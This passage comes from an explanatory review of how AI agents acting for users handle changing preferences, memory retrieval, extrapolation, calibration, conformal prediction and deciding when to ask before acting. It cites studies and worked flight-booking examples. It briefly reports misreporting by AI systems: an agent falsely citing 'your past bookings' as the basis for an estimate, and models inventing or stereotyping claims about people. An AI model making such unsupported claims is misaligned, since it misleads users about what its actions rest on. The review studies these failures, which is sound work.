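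Training helped more. In four smaller models, the researchers could read both the state of the preference and the kind of reply the model was about to give from its internal activity, but the two were almost unrelated. Ordinary training on good replies raised the share of appropriate replies from 48.0 to 55.5 per cent. Adding a reward for matching the model's internal choice of reply to what people prefer in that state raised it to 65.5 per cent. About a third of the replies were still inappropriate, and simulated users accepted only 48 per cent.

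### Changes that nobody states

Li and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the user mentions an event but not its effect. One of their simulated users likes Socratic discussion but starts to want direct advice after becoming a chief executive. The user mentions the new job but never tells the assistant about the change in preference.

The researchers generated six months of conversations for each of 360 users and wrote 4,245 questions, each with five possible replies. When a user's preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually matched the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 per cent right, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history.

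Comparisons within the test are more informative. On average, the models got 25.1 per cent right when the preference had changed and 27.9 per cent when it hadn't. When they were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent if errors were spread evenly. Both differences were consistent across models but small, so most of the difficulty came from something other than change.

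Li and colleagues isolated the problem better in a follow-up experiment with 200 questions about changed preferences. They kept only the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| Model | Full history | Relevant conversations only | With the change stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

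The models did no better when given only the relevant conversations, so their main problem was evidently working out what the event implied, not finding the right conversations. People could usually work this out. When three annotators read what the user had said about the event, the majority chose the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. But their task was easier, because the researchers told them which preference to consider and what it had been before the event.

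### Memory that brings back old choices

Long histories take a lot of computation to process, so many agents search them for entries that resemble the current request. This works badly for unstated changes. A conversation about a promotion or a diagnosis may not mention hotels, so a search for hotel preferences will miss it. In the test by Li and colleagues, a keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 per cent of questions, while picking the same number of entries at random would have found it for 22.1 per cent.

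In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect agents that place orders. They created 56 users whose histories covered 4.3 years on average. A typical user's preferences changed 48 times, with 36 additions, 8 deletions and 5 modifications. The agents did tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, using either the full history, a search by similarity, or a summary that a language model rewrote as new records arrived.

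One user switched from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March. In June, the similarity search still returned the previous year's hotpot orders, while the summary recorded the switch. In September, she asked for a Cantonese dessert. The search missed her unchanged preference for shops rated at least 4.3, and the agent ordered from a shop rated 4.0. Both errors occurred because the search selected records that resembled the request, which included the old hotpot orders when she wanted food but not the rule about ratings when she wanted dessert.

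Across all the tasks, the differences were smaller. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, completed 50 per cent of tasks with the full history, 45 per cent with the summary and 43 per cent with the search. Claude models averaged only 51 per cent even when given each user's true current preferences, so a better memory would fix only some of the failures.

### Bursts mistaken for lasting tastes

Someone planning a cruise may look at cruises every day for two weeks and never again. If an agent only counts actions, those two weeks can outweigh years of occasional interest in hiking. Purchases can also mislead. Chen and colleagues deliberately made about 20 per cent of the interactions in their histories unhelpful, including impulse interests and orders placed for other people.

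Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, looked for such patterns in more than a million social-media actions, such as likes, saves and skipped posts. They sorted 1,554 sustained interests by how they developed:

| Pattern | Share | What an agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced: the user keeps coming back | 77% | Rely on it |
| Diminishing: interest fades | 13% | Give it less weight |
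| Emerging: interest grows | 8% | Start to take it into account |
| Bursty: one short spike | 1% | Treat it as temporary unless it returns |

These shares are a poor guide to how often real tastes last. The data covered only 30 days, and the analysis started from sustained interests, which probably left out many short ones. To protect privacy, each user in the dataset combines the actions of about ten similar people, so an interest that fades in the data may not belong to any one person.

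Jiang and colleagues also tested whether AI systems stopped using an interest after the user had lost it. The failures included answers based on old interests in car shipping, cruise planning and resin art. GPT-5.5 relied on outdated interests in 25.7 per cent of cases when it used a written summary, and in 51.4 per cent when it used Mem0, a commercial memory product that stores short dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the request. Agents that searched the original files relied on outdated interests in 37 to 40 per cent of cases. They had access to the dates, but couldn't tell whether an old fact still applied just by finding it.

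### How quickly should old choices lose weight?

The simplest remedy is *time-weighting*, which makes a choice count for less as it ages. A common formula gives a choice of age *t* the weight

*w* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the *half-life*, the time it takes for the weight to halve. In the earlier flight calculation, an agent can apply this by raising the probability of each past choice to the power *w*. The refusal to pay $200 originally favoured the $120 value over the $240 value by about four to one. At half weight, it favours it by only two to one.

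A short half-life lets the agent adapt quickly, but it leaves very little evidence about rare decisions. If someone makes a certain kind of choice at intervals of length *d*, most recently one interval ago, and the half-life is *h*, a long record counts as much as 1/(2^(*d*/*h*) − 1) choices made now.

| Half-life | Groceries, bought weekly | Long-haul flight, booked yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5 | 0.0001 |
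| 26 weeks | 37 | 0.3 |
| 3 years | 225 | 3.8 |

After a lasting change, the new choices take one half-life to make up half the total weight. With a half-life of three years, an agent would take three years to give the groceries someone bought after becoming vegetarian as much weight as all the earlier ones. With a half-life of 26 weeks, it would adapt much sooner, but all of a person's past yearly flights together would count for less than one new booking.

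Rare decisions are often expensive. In Chen and colleagues' data, hotels and travel tickets each made up about 5 per cent of orders, but cost roughly 1,600 and 2,800 yuan on average. Discarding all older data can also make ordinary predictions less accurate. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 only the ten most recent turns of conversation, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.8 per cent.

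An agent can use a different half-life for each kind of decision, or measure a decision's age by the number of similar decisions made since, because a three-year-old flight booking may be the traveller's most recent one. But no choice of half-life lets the agent tell a temporary need from a lasting change. With a short one, the agent would quickly learn to book daytime flights for the surgery patient, forget the overnight ones, and keep booking daytime flights after the patient had recovered.

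Jiang and colleagues argue that a memory should also record which way a preference is changing, what evidence counts against it and when to stop using it. An entry might read "took overnight flights six times, most recently in March 2025; has refused two since". Recording this *counter-evidence* lets an agent keep using an old preference until something contradicts it, which suits rare decisions. But a lack of contradictions may only mean that the person hasn't faced the choice again.

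For a need with a known end, the agent can set an *expiry date*, such as the end of a trip or the expected date of recovery. After that date, the agent should return to the earlier preference, so it must keep its record of the earlier bookings and not rely on a summary to preserve them. When Jiang and colleagues limited a summary to about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), only 63 per cent of the facts it had once contained remained at the end, compared with 91 per cent when it had four times the space.

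If the record doesn't show whether a change is lasting, the agent can ask the user for confirmation. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, one sentence from the user raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points, and a short question could obtain that sentence. For the traveller who has just booked two daytime flights, "Should I look for daytime flights from now on, or just for this trip?" is more useful than "Do you still prefer overnight flights?", because the answer also shows whether the new preference applies beyond this trip.

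## How can a system tell that it has gone beyond the record?

An agent will ask whether an old preference still holds only if something indicates that its prediction may be wrong. But a predictor returns an approval probability for every decision, even one unlike any the person has faced before. A prediction about such an unfamiliar decision is an *extrapolation*, based on the model's assumptions instead of the choice record. Several tests can help detect extrapolation, though each misses some cases.

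### Where unsupported confidence comes from

One source is the formula, which produced the five-in-a-million chance that the traveller would pay a $600 premium.

Another source is the typical behaviour of other people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, the model Gemma was off by an average of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them, so the posts did not reduce its error. Drawing scores at random from a large population gave an error of 0.68, and that comparison alone would have suggested that Gemma had learned something from the posts.

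GPT-4's error was slightly lower with the posts (0.50) than without them (0.58). Its error was 0.2 for the most open quarter of people but about 1.1 for the least open quarter, so it did worst on the people who differed most from its usual guess. These are old models, and newer ones may use the posts better.

A language model also has default preferences of its own. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments without telling them how much risk to accept. All twelve were risk averse, but the strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold. Buchanan and Foster scored each investment as

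expected return − *β* × (standard deviation² + expected return²),

where a higher *β* means a stronger dislike of risk. The table applies their estimates for the least and most risk-averse models to two invented portfolios.

| Model | *β* | Score for 6% return, 10% standard deviation | Score for 12% return, 30% standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

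Qwen would usually pick the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. If neither the person's instructions nor their past choices show how they feel about risk, the agent's choice may depend on which company's model it uses.

The strength of these preferences was also unstable. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two often changed the odds between those two, but rarely changed which one the model preferred. An approval probability from a language model could therefore change for reasons unrelated to the principal.

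Models often fill gaps like these. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's flat. On average, 41.6 per cent of the models' claims about the person were stereotypes or fabrications. The share was 27 per cent for gifts, which the models could base on a stated hobby, and 58 per cent for flats, which the facts usually didn't cover.

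### Measuring distance from past decisions

The most direct test compares the new decision with the old ones. For each feature, such as the premium or the length of the layover, the agent lists the values the person has faced and checks whether the new value falls among them. It then finds the most similar past decision. A $600 premium fails the first step because the highest on record is $200.

The agent should also list features that have never varied. If the traveller has always flown alone, the record contains no evidence of how a child's presence would affect their choice. A model can still include a weight for travelling with children, but that weight comes entirely from its starting assumptions. The agent should check for new combinations too, since the traveller may have accepted long layovers and overnight flights but never both on the same trip.

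Some details vary every time, so past decisions can't supply them. *iPrefBench* includes 130 incomplete requests and divides the missing details into those an agent can infer from the person's history, such as their usual restaurant, and those only the person can provide, such as the time and number of diners. An agent could sort the details of a booking in the same way before looking for precedents.

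Some evidence suggests that a person's history helps mainly when it contains a precedent for the correct answer. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained a system to sort news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user. The history raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points when at least one of the six was in the correct category, and lowered it by 0.7 points when none was. An agent can't check whether the correct answer has a precedent, because that answer isn't available in advance, but it can check whether the option it proposes has one.

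The distance test assumes that the agent has chosen the right features and knows how to compare them. Suppose a new flight costs $150 extra and saves 5 hours. In one past decision, the flight cost $140 extra and saved 10 hours, and in another it cost $200 extra and saved 5 hours. The first decision is closer to the new one if the agent values an hour at $5, but the second is closer if it values an hour at $20. To tell which is closer, the agent needs to know what an hour is worth to this traveller, which is one of the things it is trying to find out.

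The test also misses any difference that the agent doesn't record. A flight may look identical to last year's even though the traveller has just had surgery. And a decision can lie well within the range of past ones without being settled by them. The traveller who paid a premium of $80 and refused one of $200 could either accept or refuse one of $120.

### Comparing models that fit equally well

If two models explain the past equally well but disagree about a new decision, the record isn't enough to choose between them. A developer can test for this by building several models with different assumptions, keeping those that fit the record about equally well, and comparing their predictions for that decision.

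Suppose the traveller paid $40 extra for a direct flight when the connecting one cost $400, and $80 extra when it cost $800. They then refused to pay $200 extra on another $800 fare. One logit model assumes that the traveller has a limit in dollars, around $120. Another assumes that the limit is a percentage of the connecting fare, around 17.5 per cent. With sensitivities of 0.03 per dollar and 0.25 per percentage point, they give these results:

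| | Limit in dollars | Limit as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the three recorded choices | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Approval probability, $60 extra on a $600 fare | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Approval probability, $600 extra on a $4,000 fare | Less than one in a million | 0.65 |

Both models fit the record equally well and make the same prediction about the cheap flight. For the expensive one, the first model predicts with near certainty that the traveller would refuse, while the second predicts that they would accept. If the agent had used only one of the models, it would have received an answer with no sign of a problem.

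This test works only if the models differ in the assumption that matters. Both of these models assume that the traveller pays for the ticket, so they could give the same answer and both be wrong about a trip that an employer pays for.

Agreement between language models can be misleading for a similar reason, especially if they see one another's answers. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models debate multiple-choice questions over several rounds. On 23.9 per cent of the questions where the models initially disagreed, all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer, so the debate removed a disagreement that had been a useful warning.

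Repeating a question with small changes has the same weakness, because a model can be consistently wrong. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) took questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered with high confidence and ran them through three smaller models, adding slight noise to the input. The noise disturbed the smaller models' internal activity about as much on questions GPT-4.1 mini got right as on those it got wrong. This evidence is indirect, since the smaller models may have made different mistakes.

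### Removing the history

A developer can also run the same prediction without the person's history. If the agent still approves the flight with about the same probability, the history probably didn't determine the verdict. This test would have caught the agent's false claim that a long layover was a good match "based on your past bookings", when its estimate came from a typical value for an hour of waiting.

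An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the record is irrelevant, though. If nearly everyone would pay $10 for a direct flight and this traveller has done so ten times, removing the history changes little, even though it supports the purchase. The verdict may also stay the same because the model overlooked useful evidence in the record. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on 5,648 real purchases by people with an average of 187 earlier interactions each. The agents struggled when the shopper's first search was vague and the products were similar, and the researchers attributed this mainly to poor use of the history.

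A changed verdict can mislead as well. A model that has learned to rely on histories may perform badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar. Developers can replace the history with someone else's instead, but then the subject matter usually changes along with the person. Romanova and colleagues compared several versions of the test:

| What replaced the user's own articles | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
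|---|---|
| Nothing, using the same model | 4.8 |
| Nothing, using a model trained without histories | 2.3 |
| A random user's articles | 10.1 |
| A similar user's articles | 3.6 |
| Other users' articles with matching categories and similar text | 0.9 |

The user's own history appears more than four times as valuable when it is compared with a random user's history as when it is compared with a model trained without histories. Most of the gap between the user's own history and a random user's came from the topics. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, that gap was still 86 per cent as large.

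Using a person's own history instead of a similar user's gave an advantage of 3.2 points for users in the training data but 0.65 points for new users, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this study. Developers should therefore test an agent on new people and try replacing each person's bookings with a similar traveller's. If the verdict stays the same, the agent may have learned only what kind of traveller the person is.

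A system can also appear to know someone by guessing from stereotypes. *APM* (2026) avoids this by assigning preferences to simulated users arbitrarily, so a model can't guess them from the user's other traits. A developer could likewise invent a business traveller who loves long layovers and check whether the agent's verdicts match the traveller's past bookings.

### Setting a confidence threshold

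In *selective prediction*, a system acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the system acts, and should raise accuracy in those cases. An *accuracy–coverage curve* plots this relationship. The study of data permissions gives one point on such a curve, with 94.4 per cent accuracy at 25.9 per cent coverage.

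Okutomi's results for 532 yes-or-no factual questions show the trade-off, although the researcher changed GPT-4.1 mini's instructions instead of a numerical threshold:

| Instructions | Coverage | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 63.9% |
| Check for problems, and abstain if necessary | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| Abstain if the question is too vague | 42.7% | 74.4% |

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. In Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a threshold of *τ* earns a system 1 − *τ* for a correct answer and costs it *τ* for a wrong one, while abstaining scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

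*p*(1 − *τ*) − (1 − *p*)*τ* = *p* − *τ*,

so the system should answer when *p* is greater than *τ*. At a threshold of 0.85, one mistake cancels out nearly six correct answers.

A system can use its confidence to tell that it has gone beyond the record if that confidence is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, including for new decisions. Terven and colleagues trained a separate program to decide which of a language model's answers to release. On questions from the same collection as its training data, the program released 30.9 per cent of the answers, compared with 20.2 per cent for a simpler confidence filter, and 14.5 per cent of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0 per cent for the filter. On a different collection, it still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answered.

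A confidence threshold can fail to filter out an extrapolation because the model may be most confident where it has the least evidence. The dollar-limit model gives a probability of almost 1 that the traveller would refuse a $600 premium, so this prediction would pass any practical threshold. Raising the threshold would remove predictions about familiar premiums before it removed this one.

### Conformal prediction

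*Conformal prediction* returns a set of options instead of a single one. It comes with a guarantee that the set will contain the person's choice at least as often as the developer requires, on average. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the standard method, which works with almost any predictor:

1. Set aside *n* past decisions that the predictor has not learned from.
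2. Give each one a surprise score, such as 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the option the person chose.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, *α*. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new menu, calculate the score that each option would have if the person chose it, and keep every option at or below the cut-off.

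Suppose an agent has set aside 13 decisions, the number that Ellis and Huang collected from each person before testing predictions. Their two highest surprise scores are 0.55 and 0.70. On a new menu, the predictor gives a direct flight a probability of 0.60, a connecting flight 0.35 and an overnight flight 0.05, so the flights' surprise scores are 0.40, 0.65 and 0.95.

| Permitted error rate | Position of the cut-off | Cut-off | Flights in the set |
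|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7, about 14% | 12th | 0.55 | Direct |
| 1/14, about 7% | 13th | 0.70 | Direct, connecting |
| 5% | 14th, which doesn't exist | None | All three |

With 13 past decisions, the lowest error rate that still lets the method exclude anything is 1/14, or about 7 per cent. If the new decision is like the 13 old ones, it has a 1 in 14 chance of being the most surprising of them all, and the old ones put no limit on how surprising it could be. With *n* past decisions the lowest rate is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5 per cent error rate requires at least 19 decisions and a 1 per cent rate at least 99, which would take about a century to collect from someone who takes one long-haul flight a year.

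In Wang and colleagues' method, the system chose an option only if it was the only one left in the set, and otherwise passed the question to a person. With a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, this would have caught 81.9 per cent of the cases in which all three models finally agreed on a wrong answer. Simple confidence thresholds caught about as many, but the conformal method also provided a guarantee and a list of the remaining options to help a person decide.

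Hullman and colleagues explain that the guarantee is an average over many new decisions and many possible sets of past ones. Like the learning guarantees discussed earlier, it can therefore hold even if the system is wrong about every trip of a rare kind. A separate guarantee for each kind of trip is possible, but would require enough past decisions of every kind. The guarantee also covers whether the set contains the person's choice, so it doesn't mean that a set with only one option is right 90 per cent of the time.

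The method also assumes that the old and new decisions are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. This fails if the person's preferences have changed or if the new decision is of an unfamiliar kind, so the guarantee is weakest for extrapolations. A theorem in *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, limits how far coverage can fall as new cases become less like the old ones. If the two have nothing in common, the theorem guarantees nothing. ("Coverage" here means how often the set contains the right answer, not how often the system acts.)

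Developers can correct for a known change by giving more weight to the past decisions that most resemble the new ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that this requires knowing how much more common each kind of decision has become, which is hard to estimate when decisions have many features. If every past premium was $200 or less, there are also no decisions about higher premiums to give more weight to. Other methods adjust the cut-off after each mistake, but someone who travels once a year would supply only one correction a year.

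A small set does not show that a decision is familiar, either. At a $600 premium, the dollar-limit model gives the connecting flight a probability of almost 100 per cent and the direct flight almost zero. Any ordinary cut-off leaves only the connecting flight in the set, so the system looks certain.

### How reliable is a language model's confidence?

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model that is 80 per cent confident in each of 100 predictions gets about 80 of them right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

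*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for predicting a person's choices. The task was to predict whether users of a Luxembourg news site would like or dislike a comment, given 3 to 71 of each user's earlier reactions. The baseline used only the share of those reactions that were likes.

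| Predictor | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned on other users | 75.8% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.006 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Without fine-tuning, the model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so no confidence threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones well. It was also less accurate than the simple baseline. Fine-tuning on the reactions of about 3,200 other people largely fixed these problems, but the test covered one website and two small models. Schwager and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models stayed calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of decision.

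A model's stated confidence may depend more on the model than on the decision it is assessing. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the items models recommended existed in the relevant catalogue. Accuracy varied widely between catalogues, but average stated confidence always fell between 67 and 86 out of 100. Claude averaged 72.9 and Mistral 84.8, and each model's average changed little between catalogues.

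Sun and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to identify their own unsupported claims about people. Qwen3-8B flagged only 13 per cent of its claims, the lowest share of any model, but a separate judge found that 48.7 per cent were unsupported, the highest share. Across the twelve models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, though with so few models the pattern is uncertain. But for most models, the self-checks were reasonably good at identifying the model's responses with the most unsupported claims. A developer could use these checks to decide which of a model's outputs to review, but not to choose between models.

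Low confidence can make a model decline to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. Models declined more often when their confidence had been low. The researchers then altered the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined less often when they raised its confidence this way and more often when they lowered it.

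Those were factual questions, and models seem much worse at abstaining when they lack information about a person. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Persona*, gave models a set of personal profiles and asked about a person whose profile was sometimes missing. When it was missing, Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer only 9.2 per cent of the time at its medium reasoning setting and 4.5 per cent at its high setting.

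Training can make this worse. Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers, and its accuracy on questions about people in the profiles rose from 38.6 to 47.8 per cent. But the share of people absent from the profiles whom it recognised as absent fell from 22.6 to 7.2 per cent. A developer who measured only accuracy on people in the profiles would have concluded that the model had improved.

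### What a verdict should display

Since each of these tests has blind spots and stated confidence is unreliable, a verdict should come with the evidence behind it. The design below is an inference from these findings, and it would need testing with real users. For the direct flight that costs $600 more than a $4,000 connecting one, the agent could show:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Past decisions relied on | Paid $40 extra on a $400 fare; paid $80 extra on an $800 fare |
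| Nearest contrary decision | Refused to pay $200 extra on an $800 fare |
| Features with no precedent | A premium above $200; a connecting fare above $800 |
| Verdict | The record does not settle the matter |

The traveller could see at once that the agent is using two small purchases to justify a large one. They might also notice that the agent is missing information, for example that their employer paid for the second trip.

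Ordinary software should fill in the first three rows from stored bookings, because a language model could invent a plausible precedent. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored fact about a user as stated, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without evidence. When they asked models to list what they could infer about a person and link each inference to evidence, a judge rejected no more than 4.6 per cent of any model's inferences. The same models made far more unsupported claims when writing a dating profile or choosing a gift.

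If the agent has no contrary decision to show, it should state how many similar offers the traveller has faced, since there may have been none.

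## When should the agent act, and when should it ask?

A list of precedents helps a traveller who has time to read it, but an agent that shows one before every purchase saves the traveller little work. The agent needs a way to decide which purchases are worth an interruption. The simplest is to weigh the burden of answering a question against the harm a mistake would do.

### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

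Let *c* be the cost of asking, mostly the principal's time and annoyance, and let *L* be the loss from a wrong action. If the approval probability is *p*, acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *c* whatever the answer is. The agent should therefore act only if (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *c*, which means

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

Suppose a question takes up $1 worth of the traveller's time.

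| Booking | Loss if wrong | Approval probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with free cancellation, where a mistake costs only a few clicks | $2 | 0.5 |
| Nonrefundable $50 train ticket | $50 | 0.98 |
| Nonrefundable $1,500 flight | $1,500 | 0.9993 |

If a mistake would cost less than a question, the threshold falls below zero and the agent should never ask.

The rule assumes that the traveller answers at once and correctly. If the fare may rise while the agent waits, the expected increase should be added to *c*. The rule also leaves out the value of an answer for later decisions. A question that settles ten later bookings may be worth asking even if this booking alone wouldn't justify it.

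### Why irreversible actions strain the rule

High thresholds require very accurate probabilities. Suppose an agent reports an approval probability of 0.99 for purchases that the traveller would approve only 90 per cent of the time. For the hotel, the true expected loss is 20 cents, so acting is still cheaper than asking. For the train ticket, the agent calculates an expected loss of 50 cents and acts, but the true expected loss is $5, five times the cost of a question.

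Nobody could check the threshold for the flight against one person's record. Even conformal prediction, described earlier, would need at least 1,499 past decisions for an error rate of 1 in 1,500.

Some losses are also hard to put a number on, such as a leaked medical record or a deleted folder of photographs. Correcting the agent after an irreversible mistake comes too late to prevent the harm, whereas a traveller can still change a refundable hotel booking. For such actions, a rule that the agent must always ask is probably safer than a calculation that depends on the fourth decimal place.

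### Asking when the models disagree

The cost rule uses a single approval probability, so it can't detect that another model with an equally good fit would have given a different one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that asks because of such disagreements. It tries to act as a particular person would, and works like this:

1. Start with a list of models of the person, each with a prior probability, and update them with Bayes' rule. Only choices that the person made count as evidence.
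2. Rank the models by posterior probability. Keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and every model above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these leading models assigns to it.
4. Choose an action at random with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks with the probability that remains.

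Here is the calculation for two leading models and two possible actions:

| | First action | Second action | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Agent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The method would have helped with the two models of how much extra the traveller will pay for a direct flight, one with a limit in dollars and the other with a limit as a percentage of the fare. At $60 extra on a $600 fare, the models nearly agree, and the agent would ask about 1 per cent of the time. At $600 extra on a $4,000 fare, the probability that the traveller would choose the direct flight is almost zero under one model and 0.65 under the other. The agent would ask 65 per cent of the time and otherwise book the connecting flight.

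The first step also prevents the loop in which an agent counts its own unchallenged actions as approvals.

But this agent asks only when its models disagree, so it may not ask when approval is doubtful. If every leading model gives a long layover a probability of 0.5, the agent never asks and books the layover half the time. This accurately imitates someone who takes such layovers half the time, but that person may have had a good reason for each choice. The cost rule would make the agent ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket, so a booking agent would need both rules.

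### What the guarantee covers

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent asks less and less often, and that its choices become more and more like the person's. They also show that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the agent in charge. The agent needs no separate training period, and it cannot start again after a mistake.

The proofs require one of the models on the list to be exactly right about the person, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. The developer must set *α* well below the prior probability of the correct model, without knowing which model that is. The result about unlikely events also assumes that the world reacts the same way whether the person or the agent chose the action. That is already false for Delta and United, which ban purchases by agents, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate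 and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. Suppose there are two actions, the correct model has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and *α* is 0.001. The theorem then limits the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities to about 4.8 trillion, so the agent could ask about every decision for trillions of decisions without exceeding the limit. The correct model would also have up to a 10 per cent chance of dropping out of the leading group at some point, in which case the results about imitation don't apply.

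In practice the agent may learn much faster. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurant features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, for three fussy clients. The agent started with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked an average of 487 times. About 12,300 of the steps in a run involved a client's request, so the agent asked about roughly 4 per cent of requests, and no client left. However, the researchers had built the simulation so that one of the agent's models was exactly right.

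### Can an agent ever stop asking?

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the same problem without Bayesian models. In each round the agent either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The score for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the scores are multiplied to give the chance of avoiding it in every round. An agent that is 98 per cent safe in each round has only a 13 per cent chance of getting through a hundred rounds, so the total risk has to stay small, not just the average.

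They first show that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

The second, more hopeful result is that the agent's rate of asking can fall to zero while its total risk approaches the mentor's, if the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The proof also assumes *local generalisation*, which means copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk no greater than a fixed multiple of the difference between the situations. A traveller who is comfortable with a 60-minute connection will probably manage with 58 minutes, but the assumption allows for much more added risk at 20 minutes.

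Even a simple rule, such as a traveller's fixed limit on what they will pay to fly direct, isn't learnable if prices can follow any sequence, because an opponent setting them could always pick one inside the range that the traveller's earlier answers had left open. The rule becomes learnable if prices come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on particular values, which is more like an ordinary market.

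Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also do their job well, in a world where each action affects what happens next. To show why such an agent needs a mentor, they describe a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't find out which is which by trying them, because it can't go back.

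Here too, the guarantee improves slowly. If *n* features describe each situation, halving the guaranteed average gap between the agent and the mentor takes about 2²ⁿ⁺² times as many decisions, which is 16 times as many for one feature and about four million times for ten. These results show that an agent can in principle become safely independent, but they don't justify independence after a few dozen bookings.

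### Do language models ask when they should?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), released in October, tests ten language models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

The test includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in only one way. For example, an agent might move a file to the Trash in one version and delete it permanently in the other. The table shows how much less often the models acted in the second version of each kind of pair.

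| Difference in the second version | Fall in how often models acted, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user didn't ask for this action | 78 to 100 |
| The action is irreversible | 17 to 63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 |
| Other people will see the result | −2 to 17 |

Researchers usually score such a test by comparing models' answers with people's. To show the weakness of this method, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for words suggesting risk or missing information. It agreed with the human labels 69.1 per cent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, or 19 per cent, whereas the models responded to between 46 and 71 per cent of them. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so it shows only that a system can score well while ignoring what matters. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that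 agreed with people most often, didn't respond to how serious a mistake would be in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

The wording of the question also affected how often a model chose to act. Across five equivalent formats, the share of scenarios in which it did so varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

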